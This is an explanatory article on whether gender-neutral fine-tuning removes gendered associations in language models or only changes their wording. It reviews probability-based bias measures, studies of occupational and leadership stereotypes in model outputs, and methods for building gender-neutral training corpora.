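# Gender-neutral fine-tuning of language models: does it remove gendered associations or only their wording?

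## What is the difference between removing an association and suppressing its wording?

Gender-neutral fine-tuning means training a language model further on text that avoids needless mention of gender. In such text, "chairman" becomes "chairperson", and "he" or "she" becomes singular "they" wherever a person's gender does not matter. Researchers who use the method hope to weaken the model's gendered associations, meaning its tendency to link a concept such as "nurse" or "manager" to one gender when the text gives no reason to. Bartl and Leavy, who fine-tuned three small models this way in *From Showgirls to Performers* (2024), reason that a chairman and a chairwoman do the same job, and that a word like "chairperson" allows the model to associate that job with people of any gender.

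A model trained on enough gender-neutral text will probably write "chairperson" more often, but it may still link the chair to a man. That link depends on probabilities and internal numbers that a reader of the model's output never sees.

### How a model arrives at a word

A language model predicts the next word of a text by giving every word in its vocabulary a probability, based on the words so far. The probabilities add up to one. In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), for example, a model given "So long and thanks for" assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write, the program draws one word at random using these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process for the next word. (The units are actually tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but in English the two mostly coincide.) Because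 each output is only one sample, a word with a probability of 0.02 will rarely appear in a handful of outputs, even though the model still assigns it that probability.

The probabilities come from a neural network whose behaviour depends on its parameters, numbers that training adjusts. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, largely sets their values. The network repeatedly predicts the next word in a very large body of text, more than 15 trillion tokens in Llama's case, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make the word that actually followed more probable. The model learns about the world as a by-product. Jurafsky and Martin's examples of what it can learn this way include the square root of 4, who wrote *A Room of One's Own*, and "The professor said that he". A model that meets many sentences like the last one may come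 to associate professors only with male pronouns, through the same process that teaches it the square root of 4.

Fine-tuning continues the same procedure on a smaller, chosen body of text. For instance, developers turn a base model, which has only been pretrained, into a chat model by training it further on questions and instructions paired with suitable responses. Jurafsky and Martin call this step instruction tuning. Gender-neutral fine-tuning applies the same procedure to different text.

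A language model turns each token into a representation, a long list of numbers, and revises it through many layers before computing the final probabilities. Words used in similar contexts tend to get similar representations. The representation of "nurse" can therefore contain information about gender even in a sentence with no gendered words, whether or not the model goes on to write "she". Researchers look for this information with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property such as gender from the representations.

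### What counts as a gendered association

The sentence "Someone shops at a cosmetics store" does not settle the person's gender, so an unbiased model asked for it should either decline to guess or give every gender the same likelihood. *Guilt by Association* (Chen, West and Gonen, 2026) applies this standard and finds that even slight cues push models away from it. In half of the test sentences, the person only walked past the shop or saw an advertisement for the activity. Across nine models, stereotypically female things in the background still raised the share of "female" answers from 14.2% to 34.8%. Since these people had done nothing stereotypical, the models cannot have been inferring gender, even poorly, from anyone's habits.

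Knowledge of gender is a different thing, and a model needs it. After "The king laughed because", the pronoun "he" is right. After "The salesperson laughed because", nothing favours it. Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025), in *Dual Debiasing*, call the one factual gender and the other stereotypical, and point out that a model without the factual kind could not name the first woman to win a Nobel Prize or keep to the pronouns that a user has stated. They also separate the two numerically. Each profession word has a score for factual gender (f) and a score for stereotype (s), both running from −1 for female to 1 for male, and the researchers fit a line to the model's pronoun probabilities:

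P(he) − P(she) = a × s + b × f + c

Here *a* measures how strongly stereotypes influence the choice of pronoun, *b* measures how strongly factual gender influences it, and *c* is a general lean towards "he". Debiasing is any change to data, training or parameters that aims to reduce gendered associations. Good debiasing would bring *a* to zero and leave *b* unchanged.

Stereotypes are harder to separate from labour-market facts, because the two often agree. Some tests even use employment statistics to define what counts as a stereotype. *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov, 2022) uses sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was busy", which it classifies as stereotypical or not according to US labour statistics. Such statistics describe a population, so they don't by themselves justify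 a model's preference for "she" when it refers to a particular secretary. A model should answer correctly when a user asks what share of secretaries are women, but it can still leave the gender of one unnamed secretary open.

The objection also applies to only some gendered associations. In *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*, Guilbeault and Srinivasa Desikan (2026) compared the gender associations of roughly 100,000 English words and phrases in 12 language models with human ratings of how concrete each term is. Abstract terms leaned male in all 12 models. The average correlation between masculinity and concreteness was weak (−0.17), but the difference is visible at the extremes. On a scale from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete), the most feminine tenth of terms averaged 3.42 and the most masculine tenth 2.83. Employment figures cannot directly explain this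 lean, because abstract terms such as "justice" and "knowledge" are not occupations.

### An invented example

Suppose a model has to continue "The manager said that", and that only three words matter. All the figures in this table are invented.

| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "he" | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Probability of "she" | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Probability of "they" | 0.10 | 0.90 |
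| "he" divided by "she" | 4 | 4 |
| Log-odds of "he" to "she" | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| "he" minus "she" | 0.54 | 0.06 |

The model's wording has changed almost completely, from nine in ten continuations being gendered to nine in ten being neutral. But "he" is still four times as likely as "she". The log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, are 1.39 both before and after fine-tuning. A value of 0 would mean that the two pronouns were equally likely.

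This can happen easily because of how a model computes probabilities. It gives every word a score, raises *e* to the power of each score, and divides each result by their total. The total cancels when one probability is divided by another, so the log-odds of "he" to "she" are the score of "he" minus the score of "she" and don't depend on the score of "they". Adding about 4.39 to the score of "they", with no other change, produces the entire change in the table. Fine-tuning that did only this would have taught the model to prefer a pronoun without teaching it anything about managers.

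The old gender bias would then reappear wherever the neutral word is unavailable. For example, a translator working into German normally has to choose between a masculine and a feminine form for "the doctor", and Limisiewicz and colleagues test models with prompts of this kind. In the invented example, removing "they" and rescaling the remaining probabilities gives "he" 0.80 and "she" 0.20, both before and after fine-tuning.

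In the last row of the table, the plain difference between "he" and "she" falls from 0.54 to 0.06, so a bias score based on that difference would show a large but misleading improvement. *DiFair* (Zakizadeh, Eskandari Miandoab and Pilehvar, 2023) reports a similar problem with a benchmark that uses such differences. Compressed versions of the models BERT and RoBERTa appeared far less biased than the originals in sentences without gender cues. But the compressed models had also become worse at filling a gap with any gendered word, even where the sentence called for one. A gendered word was BERT's top choice in 80% of such cases, but the compressed version's in only 58%. Male and female words had probably both become less likely, which shrank the gap between them. The benchmark detects the problem because it also scores sentences in which the gender is plain, where the compressed models did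 badly.

The opposite outcome is also possible. If the invented model had ended with 0.45 for "he", 0.45 for "she" and 0.10 for "they", its wording would be as gendered as before, but its probabilities would no longer show this association.

### Four tests

Removing an association means that the model no longer links managers to men, while suppressing its wording means that the model still makes the link but seldom expresses it. Four tests help to distinguish the two, and each is harder to pass than the one before.

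| Test | Result that counts for removal | Result that counts for suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Wording: which words does the model produce? | The gendered words that still occur divide evenly | Neutral words dominate, and the few gendered ones lean as before |
| Remaining probabilities: how does the model divide probability between "he" and "she"? | Log-odds near 0 after "the manager", still high after "the king" | Log-odds unchanged while "they" rises |
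| Transfer: what happens in sentences and tasks unlike the training text? | The lean shrinks there as well | The lean shrinks only in sentences that resemble the training text |
| Recovery: can a probe read the association, or does retraining bring it back? | A probe finds little, and the association returns no faster than a model without it would learn it | A probe reads it easily, or brief retraining restores it |

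Counting words is the easiest test, and it needs no access to a model's inner workings. It is much better at showing that fine-tuning failed to remove an association than at showing that it succeeded. In twenty continuations from the invented model after fine-tuning, about eighteen will use "they" and one or two will use "he". That is far too few gendered pronouns to tell a four-to-one ratio of "he" to "she" from an even split.

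Reading the probabilities directly avoids that difficulty. Chen and colleagues run a sentence through the model, add up the probabilities of female words such as "She" in the next position, do the same for male words, and compare the resulting log-odds with those after a neutral control sentence. They could do this only with base models. Chat models gave these words negligible probability, most likely because the chat format makes them predict a structural marker there. Evidence about the association in chat models, which are the systems most people use, therefore has to come mainly from other methods.

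A result about a model's probabilities also does not necessarily hold for the text it writes. The evidence for this is indirect because it comes from a related problem, misgendering, where a model uses the wrong pronoun for someone although the text has already given the right one. In *Agree to Disagree?*, Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025) tested six models for misgendering, using both probabilities and generated text. The two kinds of test disagreed in 20.2% of cases, and on one of the three datasets the correlation between them was close to zero for most models and pronouns.

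The transfer test is needed because a model could learn a habit tied to certain kinds of sentence. There is indirect evidence of this from counterfactual augmentation, a related method in which researchers add copies of the training sentences with the genders swapped. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned this way do well on some datasets and categories of bias but generalise poorly to others. Poor transfer shows that training did not remove the association everywhere, but it does not prove that the association is intact underneath, since training might have removed it in some contexts.

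The recovery test checks whether an association remains inside the model. Orgad and colleagues call debiasing superficial when the outputs improve but the association can still be read or recovered, and one of their experiments shows that this happens in practice. They trained only a final layer on top of an unchanged pretrained model to predict people's occupations from their biographies, using data with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation. Measured bias in the predictions fell. The language model itself had not changed, so the improvement could not have come from removing associations inside it.

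A recovery test can also be too severe. Ordinary text is full of gendered associations, so retraining on it would teach them even to a model that had none. The sensible comparison is with a model that never learned the association. The clearest standard for this comes from research on machine unlearning, which tries to make models forget particular training data. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) defines the ideal result as the model that developers would get by training again without the unwanted data. *Position* (2026), a paper on the overuse of the term "machine unlearning", would reserve the term for methods that aim at this result. It counts merely lowering the likelihood of certain outputs as suppression. The standard is hard to apply to gender because the link between managers and men runs through the whole pretraining text, not a separate set of documents. The nearest thing to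 a reference model would be one trained on neutral text from the start.

Fine-tuning, by contrast, starts from what the model learned in pretraining. *Suppression or Deletion* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter, though the evidence is again indirect because the study used image classifiers. The researchers trained a pretrained model for its task without any pictures of birds, after which it recognised none. When they restored the relevant internal features, its accuracy on birds rose to between 95.7% and 99.6%, depending on the layer. They took the restored values from a model that did recognise birds and amplified them tenfold, so the result is clearer evidence that the later layers could still use such features than that the retrained model still produced them.

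Removal and suppression are two ends of a scale, and few real cases will lie at either end. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) places a middle level between suppressed behaviour and full removal, where the model's representations still hold the information in weakened form. Gendered associations can weaken in the same way. If the log-odds in the invented example had dropped from 1.39 to 0.69, "he" would be twice as likely as "she" instead of four times, and a probe might still find gender in the representation of "manager", though less easily. The degree of removal may also differ between occupations in the same model, for example between managers and nurses.

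## What gendered associations do language models show for occupations and leadership?

Language models tend to guess a person's gender from stereotypes about work and hobbies, and many use different words to write about men and women. But when researchers ask them directly whether men or women make better managers, their answers lean slightly towards women. Most of the models in the 2026 studies date from 2024 and 2025, and many are small open models rather than the systems most people use.

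### Guessing gender from an occupation or activity

To test such guesses, Chen and colleagues collected 124 gender-stereotyped concepts, including occupations (such as nurse, librarian, soldier and truck driver), sports, shops, academic fields and life priorities. Among the priorities, "wedding" and "children" are stereotyped as female, and "executive" and "salary" as male. Each concept appears in direct sentences, such as "Someone works as a nurse", and indirect sentences, such as "Someone read a news story about a nurse". The nine models were the base and chat versions of four small open models from 2024 (Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B) and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 2025.

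Female concepts in the background more than doubled the share of "female" answers. Over all the concepts, male and female, a mere presence in the scene moved the models' answers 73% as far as direct involvement did. For the four base models, the researchers also measured the shift in the probabilities themselves:

shift = ln(F ÷ M) after the test sentence − ln(F ÷ M) after the control sentence

F and M are the total probabilities of female and male words in the next position. As an invented example, suppose F is 0.02 and M is 0.04 after "Someone was walking down the street", and both are 0.03 after "Someone walked past a cosmetics store". The log-odds rise from −0.69 to 0, a shift of 0.69, so the odds of a female word double. For male concepts the researchers reverse the sign, so a positive shift always means a move towards the stereotype.

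The average shift was 0.81 for direct sentences and 0.66 for indirect ones, or 81% as large. In terms of odds, this means that a person's own involvement made the stereotyped gender about 2.2 times as likely relative to the other, and something in the background made it about 1.9 times as likely. The results for each model, with female and male concepts apart, are less even:

| Base model | Female concepts, direct | Female concepts, indirect | Male concepts, direct | Male concepts, indirect |
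|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.30 | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.27 | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.23 | 1.02 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.19 | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.08 |

Female concepts had the larger effect everywhere, but part of that difference is an artefact of the control sentences. Gender-neutral things such as a coffee shop also moved the models slightly towards female words, by 0.11 to 0.23 in the indirect sentences, which inflates the figures for female concepts and shrinks those for male ones. There is little doubt about the direction of the effect, since 119 of the 124 concepts moved the average of the four models towards the stereotype even when they appeared only in the background.

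Gendered associations seem to be one case of a more general tendency for concepts in a prompt to influence unrelated parts of the answer. Chen and colleagues also gave the models prompts such as "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is", and the answers shifted towards koalas even though the prompt didn't connect them with Michael. In four of the nine models, the effect was stronger when the prompt was about two people than when it was about one. A word like "nurse" can probably influence the pronouns used for other people in a text in the same way. However, the averages combine all kinds of concepts, so they don't show how strong the association is for occupations alone.

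A shift away from a control sentence also doesn't show which way a model leans to begin with. Belem, Seshadri and colleagues (2024), in *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?*, measured that starting point in 28 older models, including Llama 2, OLMo and early versions of Mistral. They wanted sentences with almost nothing in them to suggest a gender, so they gave each word a score based on the Pile, a large public collection of training text:

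score = log(how often the word occurs near "she" ÷ how often it occurs near "he")

The researchers scored each word by comparing how often it appears with "he" and with "she", relative to how common each pronoun is. They discarded any sentence containing a word whose score was too far from zero. The remaining sentences came in pairs, such as "We appreciate that he's here" and the same sentence with "she". A model passed the test on a pair if neither version was more than 1.65 times as probable as the other. The models passed the test on only 9% to 41% of the pairs.

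The gender that the models preferred varied with the sentence. Of the 28 models, 22 preferred "he" in the sentence above, but most preferred "she" for someone who "plans adventurous vacations every year", an example Belem gives in AIhub's *Are models biased on text without gender-related language?* (2024). The models consistently favoured men in two of the five sets of sentences, both from older tests about occupations. So even without the most strongly gendered words, the models tended to treat an unspecified worker as a man.

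The pass mark is demanding, though, because the test of the models, unlike the word scores, does not adjust for one pronoun being more common than the other. If "he" were twice as common as "she" in a model's training text, the model could fail many pairs just by reproducing that ratio. It would still lean towards men, but not because of anything it had learned about a particular job.

### Matching candidates to jobs

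The words used to describe leadership partly explain its association with men. Agentic words, such as "competitive" and "decisive", convey assertiveness and command, while communal words, such as "supportive" and "collaborative", convey warmth and cooperation. People stereotypically see men as agentic and women as communal, and they conventionally picture leaders as agentic too.

In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs Applied to Recruitment*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) tested whether this vocabulary changes how models match people to jobs. They prepared 40 artificial job postings, half with agentic wording and half with communal wording, and had six small open models from 2024 and 2025 act as recruiters: Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 3 4B, Qwen 3 8B, Phi 3 Mini and a 7B version of DeepSeek-R1. Each model rated how strongly it would recommend the job to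 a candidate on a scale from 1 to 10. The prompt gave only two details about the candidate: their gender and that they were exploring new opportunities.

| Average recommendation | Agentic posting | Communal posting |
|---|---|---|
| Female candidate | 6.72 | 7.53 |
| Male candidate | 6.85 | 7.11 |

Women scored significantly lower for agentic postings than for communal ones, by about 0.8 points. The corresponding difference for men, about 0.3 points, was not significant. The agentic postings also had more senior-sounding titles, such as "Regional Director" compared with "Patient Care Coordinator", so the researchers tested titles and descriptions separately. Women still scored 0.69 points lower for the agentic descriptions when the titles were hidden. Titles alone had no significant effect for either gender.

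The models mainly steered women towards communal jobs rather than scoring them lower overall. Women scored only 0.13 points below men for agentic postings, and 0.42 points above them for communal ones. The shift was significant for women and not for men, but this does not establish that the two shifts differ. Individually, only DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 and Phi 3 showed a significant effect for women. Kitahara and Yamaguchi acknowledge that such bare candidate profiles probably make the effects larger than they would be with full résumés.

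The effect also disappeared when the researchers told the same models to act as a male or female job seeker and rate their own interest in each posting. In the female role, the models rated agentic postings 8.35 and communal ones 8.47, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Kitahara and Yamaguchi suggest that safety training deals more directly with first-person stereotyped statements than with judgements about whether someone else suits a job. That is plausible, but they did not test it.

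### Writing about men and women

In other experiments, researchers tell a model someone's gender, or give a name that implies it, and compare the resulting texts. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, took 30 anonymous profiles from a German job-matching service and had models turn each one into a résumé under 40 different names. The models were GPT-4o-mini from 2024, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and three sizes of Qwen 3 from 2025. The résumés under male and female names contained similar numbers of agentic words and similar numbers of communal words.

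They still differed in other ways. The researchers deleted the names and merged gendered job nouns, so that "Beraterin" (a female consultant) became "Berater". They then trained a simple classifier to predict from the remaining words whether the original name was male or female. It was right for 82.5% of GPT-4o-mini's résumés, 87.7% of Gemini's and 67.0% of those from the 8B version of Qwen 3, compared with 50% for guessing. For all three models, the most reliable predictor was "Fachkraft", a gender-neutral noun for a skilled worker, which was associated with women. For men, Gemini more often wrote "Profi", and GPT-4o-mini more often used the gendered noun for a specialist ("Fachmann" or "Fachfrau", which the clean-up had merged).

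This may be a result of grammar rather than a stereotype about women's abilities. A model describing a woman might avoid "Fachmann" because it is grammatically masculine, and use the neutral noun instead of "Fachfrau". But if models use a neutral word mainly for women, people reading résumés could learn to treat it as a sign that the applicant is a woman.

A second study also found near-equality, although the researchers asked for it in the prompt. In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B, a model from late 2024, use short biographies to write career-plan essays for students. The biographies came in pairs, identical except for the name and pronouns. A classifier labelled each sentence of the essays as agentic or communal, and an essay's agency score is its share of agentic sentences.

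| Prompt | Agency score, men | Agency score, women |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.610 | 0.591 |
| Biased | 0.631 | 0.288 |

The neutral prompt told the model to go by experience and skills and not to invoke gender stereotypes, while the biased prompt told it to steer men and women towards stereotypical careers, so neither result shows what the model does by default. The biased essays do show that the model could readily produce the stereotype without being told which adjectives go with which gender. It did so almost entirely by making the essays about women less agentic.

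Under the neutral prompt, the model also recommended male-dominated occupations (those in which men hold over 60% of US jobs) to 67.5% of the men and 67.5% of the women. Hossain and colleagues interpret this as a default preference for male-dominated occupations. It could equally reflect which careers suited the four biographies, and fair treatment of identical biographies would produce identical percentages.

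The same researchers then asked 123 university students to write such essays. In essays written without AI assistance, male subjects had agency scores 0.117 higher than female subjects. The gap was 0.032 with the neutrally prompted assistant and 0.242 with the biased one. None of the 42 students who used the biased assistant reported noticing anything unusual about its suggestions.

Larger and newer models showed a gender gap without being told to avoid or use stereotypes. *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (Pauli, Barrett and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 from August 2025. Each of the 150 requests had two versions, such as a message asking "my female coworker" or "my male coworker" to swap lunch shifts. Another model, GPT-4o, compared the two replies on 19 features of style and scored each difference from −3 to 3.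 It then repeated the comparison with the replies in reverse order, to cancel out any preference for the first text.

Across the models, messages to women tended to be more affectionate, polite and communal, while messages to men were more direct and agentic. For example, Llama 3.3's message persuading a brother to learn a language mentioned careers and gaining a new skill, while its message to a sister promised quality time together. GPT-5 had a significantly larger overall gap than the older, less capable GPT-4.1. GPT-5 mini, the only model the researchers tested in 15 other languages, produced much the same pattern in those languages.

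To check whether an AI judge was reacting to words like "bro" instead of the style of the messages, the researchers replaced the gendered words in Llama 3.3's texts with neutral ones and ran the comparison again. The results across the 19 features hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.991 between the old and new scores for messages. Human readers also more often picked the messages to women as the warmer ones. Replacing the gendered words left the difference in tone almost unchanged, but the researchers only edited finished texts and did not train a model on them.

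The contrast was already visible in early ChatGPT. Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, asked it for reference letters for two 22-year-old students at the same university. It praised Kelly's interpersonal skills and called her "well-liked", while it called Joseph "a natural leader". Wan and colleagues found significant gender differences in letters from both ChatGPT and Alpaca, an open model of the time. According to research they cite on human-written letters, employers generally respond better to agentic language, so such differences could affect someone's prospects.

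The gap may depend on how much the prompt leaves to the model. The German résumés followed a fixed format and detailed profiles, with about 95 answers each. The career plans were based on a biography. The persuasive messages and the letters for Kelly and Joseph were based on little more than the request and a gender. These studies also differ in their languages, models and measures, so the comparison is only suggestive. But two of them tested Llama 3.3 70B, which produced a clear gap in the messages and almost none in the neutrally prompted essays.

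### Judging male and female managers

*BiasLab* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten language models rate male or female managers as more effective. The models, mostly released in 2025, were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-4.7 Flash, MiMo V2 Flash and Kimi K2. Each responded in 12 languages to the claim "Male managers tend to be more effective than female managers" and to the reverse claim. Answers were scored from −2 for strong disagreement to +2 for strong agreement. The researchers reversed the sign of the scores for the second claim and then averaged all the scores, so a negative average favours women.

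All ten totals were negative, from −0.18 for DeepSeek V3.2 to −0.51 for GPT-5.2. The lean was small compared with the variation in the answers, with the average divided by the standard deviation between −0.16 and −0.36. The lean did not reverse in any language.

Guey and colleagues' scores suggest that most models disagreed both that men manage better and that women do, but disagreed more strongly about men. This is weaker than their own interpretation, a preference for female managers that includes some endorsement of the claim in women's favour. GPT-5.2 scored −2.00 on the claim for men and +0.98 on the claim for women, which average to the −0.51 above. Because the sign is reversed for the claim for women, +0.98 means that GPT-5.2 disagreed with that claim too, but less strongly. Nine of the ten models show this pattern, and Llama 4 Maverick was close to neutral on the claim for women.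 One likely reason for the pattern is that the claim about men repeats a familiar prejudice, which developers train chat models to avoid.

The evidence that models favour women in hiring decisions is stronger. Guey and colleagues cite a study by Rozado in which all 22 models favoured candidates with female names across 70 professions, and another by An and colleagues in which women received higher scores across about 361,000 résumé assessments. Any account of gendered associations in language models must fit these results as well as those on pronouns and tone.

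### How both directions can occur

The results are compatible because the experiments measure different things. Expecting an unnamed manager to be a man concerns how common male managers are, whereas rating male managers as more effective concerns how well they do the job. Someone could think that most managers are men and that women manage just as well. Similarly, a model can assign a high probability to "he" after "the manager" and still firmly reject the claim that men manage better.

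A chat model that has learned to reject sexist claims can still word messages to women differently from messages to men. A request for a message to a female coworker doesn't resemble those claims because it doesn't ask for an opinion about women, but the model can draw on patterns in how people write to women. Each phrase may be harmless by itself, and the difference becomes visible only when someone compares many messages to women with the corresponding messages to men.

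A model's scores can reflect both a general tendency to favour women, which would raise their scores for every job, and an association between women and communal work, which would raise them mainly for communal postings. The recruiter experiment fits a combination of the two, because women averaged slightly higher than men overall, but their scores fell more than men's when the language became agentic. Reporting only the overall average would hide the association with particular kinds of work, and testing only agentic postings would show women slightly behind men.

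The results are also hard to compare because few of the experiments tested the same model in the same form. The base version of Mistral 7B had the largest average shift of the four models in Chen and colleagues' indirect sentences, but the chat version was not among the three models that individually lowered women's scores for agentic postings. Chat training might explain the difference, or it might be that guessing a pronoun is a different task from rating a candidate. It could also be chance, because each model rated only 20 postings of each kind for each gender.

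## How is a gender-neutral corpus made, and how does training on it act on a model?

Researchers make gender-neutral corpora mostly with software, because even a small corpus contains too many sentences to rewrite by hand. Bartl and Leavy first compiled a catalogue of gendered nouns, with a neutral alternative for each. They then used the catalogue and an existing program for pronouns to rewrite text from Wikipedia, news sites and other web pages.

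### Compiling the catalogue

Many gendered English nouns can be recognized by their beginning or ending. Bartl and Leavy searched 200 million tokens of OpenWebText2, a collection of web text, for singular nouns ending in "-man", "-woman", "-boy", "-girl", "-manship" or "-womanship", or beginning with "man-", "woman-", "boy-" or "girl-". They required the hyphen in "man-" to exclude words like "manager" and "mandate".

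Such a search still finds many words that have nothing to do with gender. Bartl and Leavy went through the results by hand, removing "german", "ramen", surnames and misspellings, and kept 663 words. They looked each one up in BabelNet, an online dictionary that combines Wikipedia with several other sources, and dropped those without an entry, which left 417. Finally, they checked the list by hand again, removing words like "boycott" and "batgirl" and adding masculine counterparts that the search had missed. The final list had about 355 words.

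The raw text was heavily skewed towards men. "Spokesman" occurred 44,004 times and "spokeswoman" 14,044, and "congressman" occurred 4,551 times and "congresswoman" 419. Words with a feminine beginning or ending make up about a fifth of the catalogue.

Bartl and Leavy chose one neutral alternative for each word. Often they changed the ending ("chairperson") or dropped the beginning ("crush" for "man-crush"). Where English already had a neutral word, such as "firefighter", they used that. Otherwise they chose a synonym ("assassin" for "hitman") or formed a noun from the verb ("hunter" for "huntsman"). Their catalogue has 692 pairs, including plurals. An earlier list in *NeuTral Rewriter* (Vanmassenhove, Emmery and Shterionov, 2021) has 91.

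Some of the replacements are odd. "Baseman", a position in baseball, becomes "baseperson". "Man-eater" becomes "cannibal", which is wrong for a tiger, and "bondsman" becomes "slave", which is wrong for someone who posts bail. A few replacements are still gendered, such as "feminine" for "girlish", although "boyish" becomes "childish". Bartl and Leavy acknowledge that they replaced words without regard to context, and that this may have produced ungrammatical or nonsensical sentences.

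### Rewriting the sentences

The software skipped any noun that was part of a name. "Cowboy" becomes "cow herder" in ordinary text, for example, but the Dallas Cowboys should keep their name. After replacing the nouns, Bartl and Leavy used Vanmassenhove and colleagues' program, the NeuTral Rewriter, to turn "he" and "she" into singular "they". One of their examples begins like this at each stage:

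| Stage | Beginning of the sentence |
|---|---|
| Original | "He told newsmen at the scene that…" |
| After replacing nouns | "He told reporters at the scene that…" |
| After rewriting pronouns | "They told reporters at the scene that…" |

The last version no longer gives the speaker's gender, but it also leaves unclear whether one person spoke or several.

Bartl and Leavy cut 250 million tokens to 50 million to save computing time, then kept only the lines in which they had replaced a noun. This left about 514,000 tokens. They made two versions of the corpus, one with only the nouns replaced and one with the pronouns rewritten as well.

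Training on the version with only the nouns replaced could teach a model that spokespersons are usually men. If "The spokesman said he" becomes "The spokesperson said he", the sentence now links a neutral noun to a male pronoun. "Spokesman" was about three times as common as "spokeswoman" in the web text, so most pronouns referring to the new "spokespersons" would probably be male.

Pronouns are harder to rewrite than nouns because a program has to analyze the sentence's grammar. *They, Them, Theirs* (Sun, Webster and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "His dream is to be a fireman when he grows up", which should become "Their dream is to be a firefighter when they grow up". "Grows" has to change because its subject is now "they", but "is" stays because its subject is "dream". "Her" is also difficult because it becomes "their" in "her book" and "them" in "I gave it to her".

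The first version of the NeuTral Rewriter used software that identifies parts of speech and grammatical relations to choose the right pronoun, then a grammar checker to correct the verbs. It sometimes made mistakes, such as changing "He saw her run fast" to "They saw their run fast" and "He's worked hard" to "They are worked hard". Vanmassenhove and colleagues then trained a neural network on about 2.3 million Reddit sentences that the first version had rewritten. The network made 6 errors in 500 test sentences from Reddit, compared with 43 for the first version, and 8 errors in 500 sentences from film subtitles, compared with 24.

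Grammatical mistakes are therefore probably too rare to matter much for training, but they may not be evenly distributed. Sun and colleagues' programs made more mistakes in sentences about women, partly because "her" can become either "them" or "their".

General-purpose language models can also do the rewriting when instructed. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (2026) used Llama 3.3 70B to write neutral versions of gendered sentences. An older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, sometimes changed the meaning. In one example from *Evaluating Gender Bias in the Translation of Gender-Neutral Languages into English* (2023), it changed "She saw her play" to "They saw themselves play".

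A sentence can also lose information even when the program makes no mistakes. The NeuTral Rewriter processes one sentence at a time and cannot change one person's pronouns while leaving another's alone, so "He saw her" becomes "They saw them". It also rewrites pronouns for people whose gender is known, such as a king or a named woman. Training on such sentences could weaken a model's accurate gender associations along with its stereotypes. Sun and colleagues reduced the confusion between people by using only sentences whose pronouns all have the same gender, and they advise against using their program on text that hasn't been selected this way.

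### Four ways to treat gendered text

Neutral rewriting is one of several ways to change training text. Counterfactual augmentation adds gender-swapped copies. Balancing selects examples so that men and women appear equally often in each occupation or context. Scrubbing deletes names and gendered words without replacing them.

Suppose a corpus contains 100 sentences beginning "The manager said that", of which 80 continue with "he" and 20 with "she".

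| Treatment | Change to the 100 sentences | Pronouns afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral rewriting | "he" and "she" become "they" | 100 "they" |
| Counterfactual augmentation | a swapped copy joins each sentence | 100 "he", 100 "she" |
| Balancing | 60 of the "he" sentences go | 20 "he", 20 "she" |
| Scrubbing | the pronouns go | none |

Augmentation and balancing produce text in which managers are women as often as men, which is direct evidence against the association between managers and men. Neutral rewriting and scrubbing only remove evidence for that association. If a model already associates managers with men, the rewritten sentences contain no evidence that half of managers are women.

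Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019), in *It's All in the Name*, describe an early form of counterfactual augmentation that swaps the words in 124 pairs. A corpus containing "the woman cleaned the kitchen" would gain a copy with "the man". Swapping words without regard to context can produce nonsense, such as "he has hot flashes because of menopause", an example in *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* (2024). Hall Maudslay and colleagues also worried that duplicating every text makes word frequencies unnatural. Their alternative, counterfactual substitution, swaps the genders in each document with a probability of one half and adds no copies. In the invented example, this would give about 50 sentences with "he" and 50 with "she". *Rewriting History* (2025) applies pronoun swapping earlier, to pretraining documents about stereotyped professions.

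Swapping gendered words but not names can produce mismatches such as "Elizabeth" with "he". One version of augmentation avoids them by leaving pronouns unchanged when they refer to a named person. But a text such as "Tom ... He is a successful and powerful executive" then appears twice in the same form, which strengthens the link between men and executives. Hall Maudslay and colleagues therefore swapped first names as well. They paired the 2,500 most frequent names of each gender so that both names in a pair were about equally common and equally typical of their gender.

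Balancing needs no rewriting, so it doesn't create nonsensical sentences, but it can discard a lot of text (60% in the invented example). It also equalises only what the researchers count. If the male managers in the remaining sentences mostly dismiss people and the female managers mostly comfort them, the stereotype remains even though the numbers of men and women are equal. Augmentation handles this better because every sentence appears with both genders.

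Scrubbing is better suited to classifiers than to models that write. *Bias in Bios* (2019), a study of software that predicts people's occupations from their online biographies, deleted each person's first name and eleven other words, such as "he", "her", "himself" and "mrs". A classifier can still work with the remaining text, but a language model trained on it would learn to leave out pronouns.

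### What neutral rewriting leaves in place

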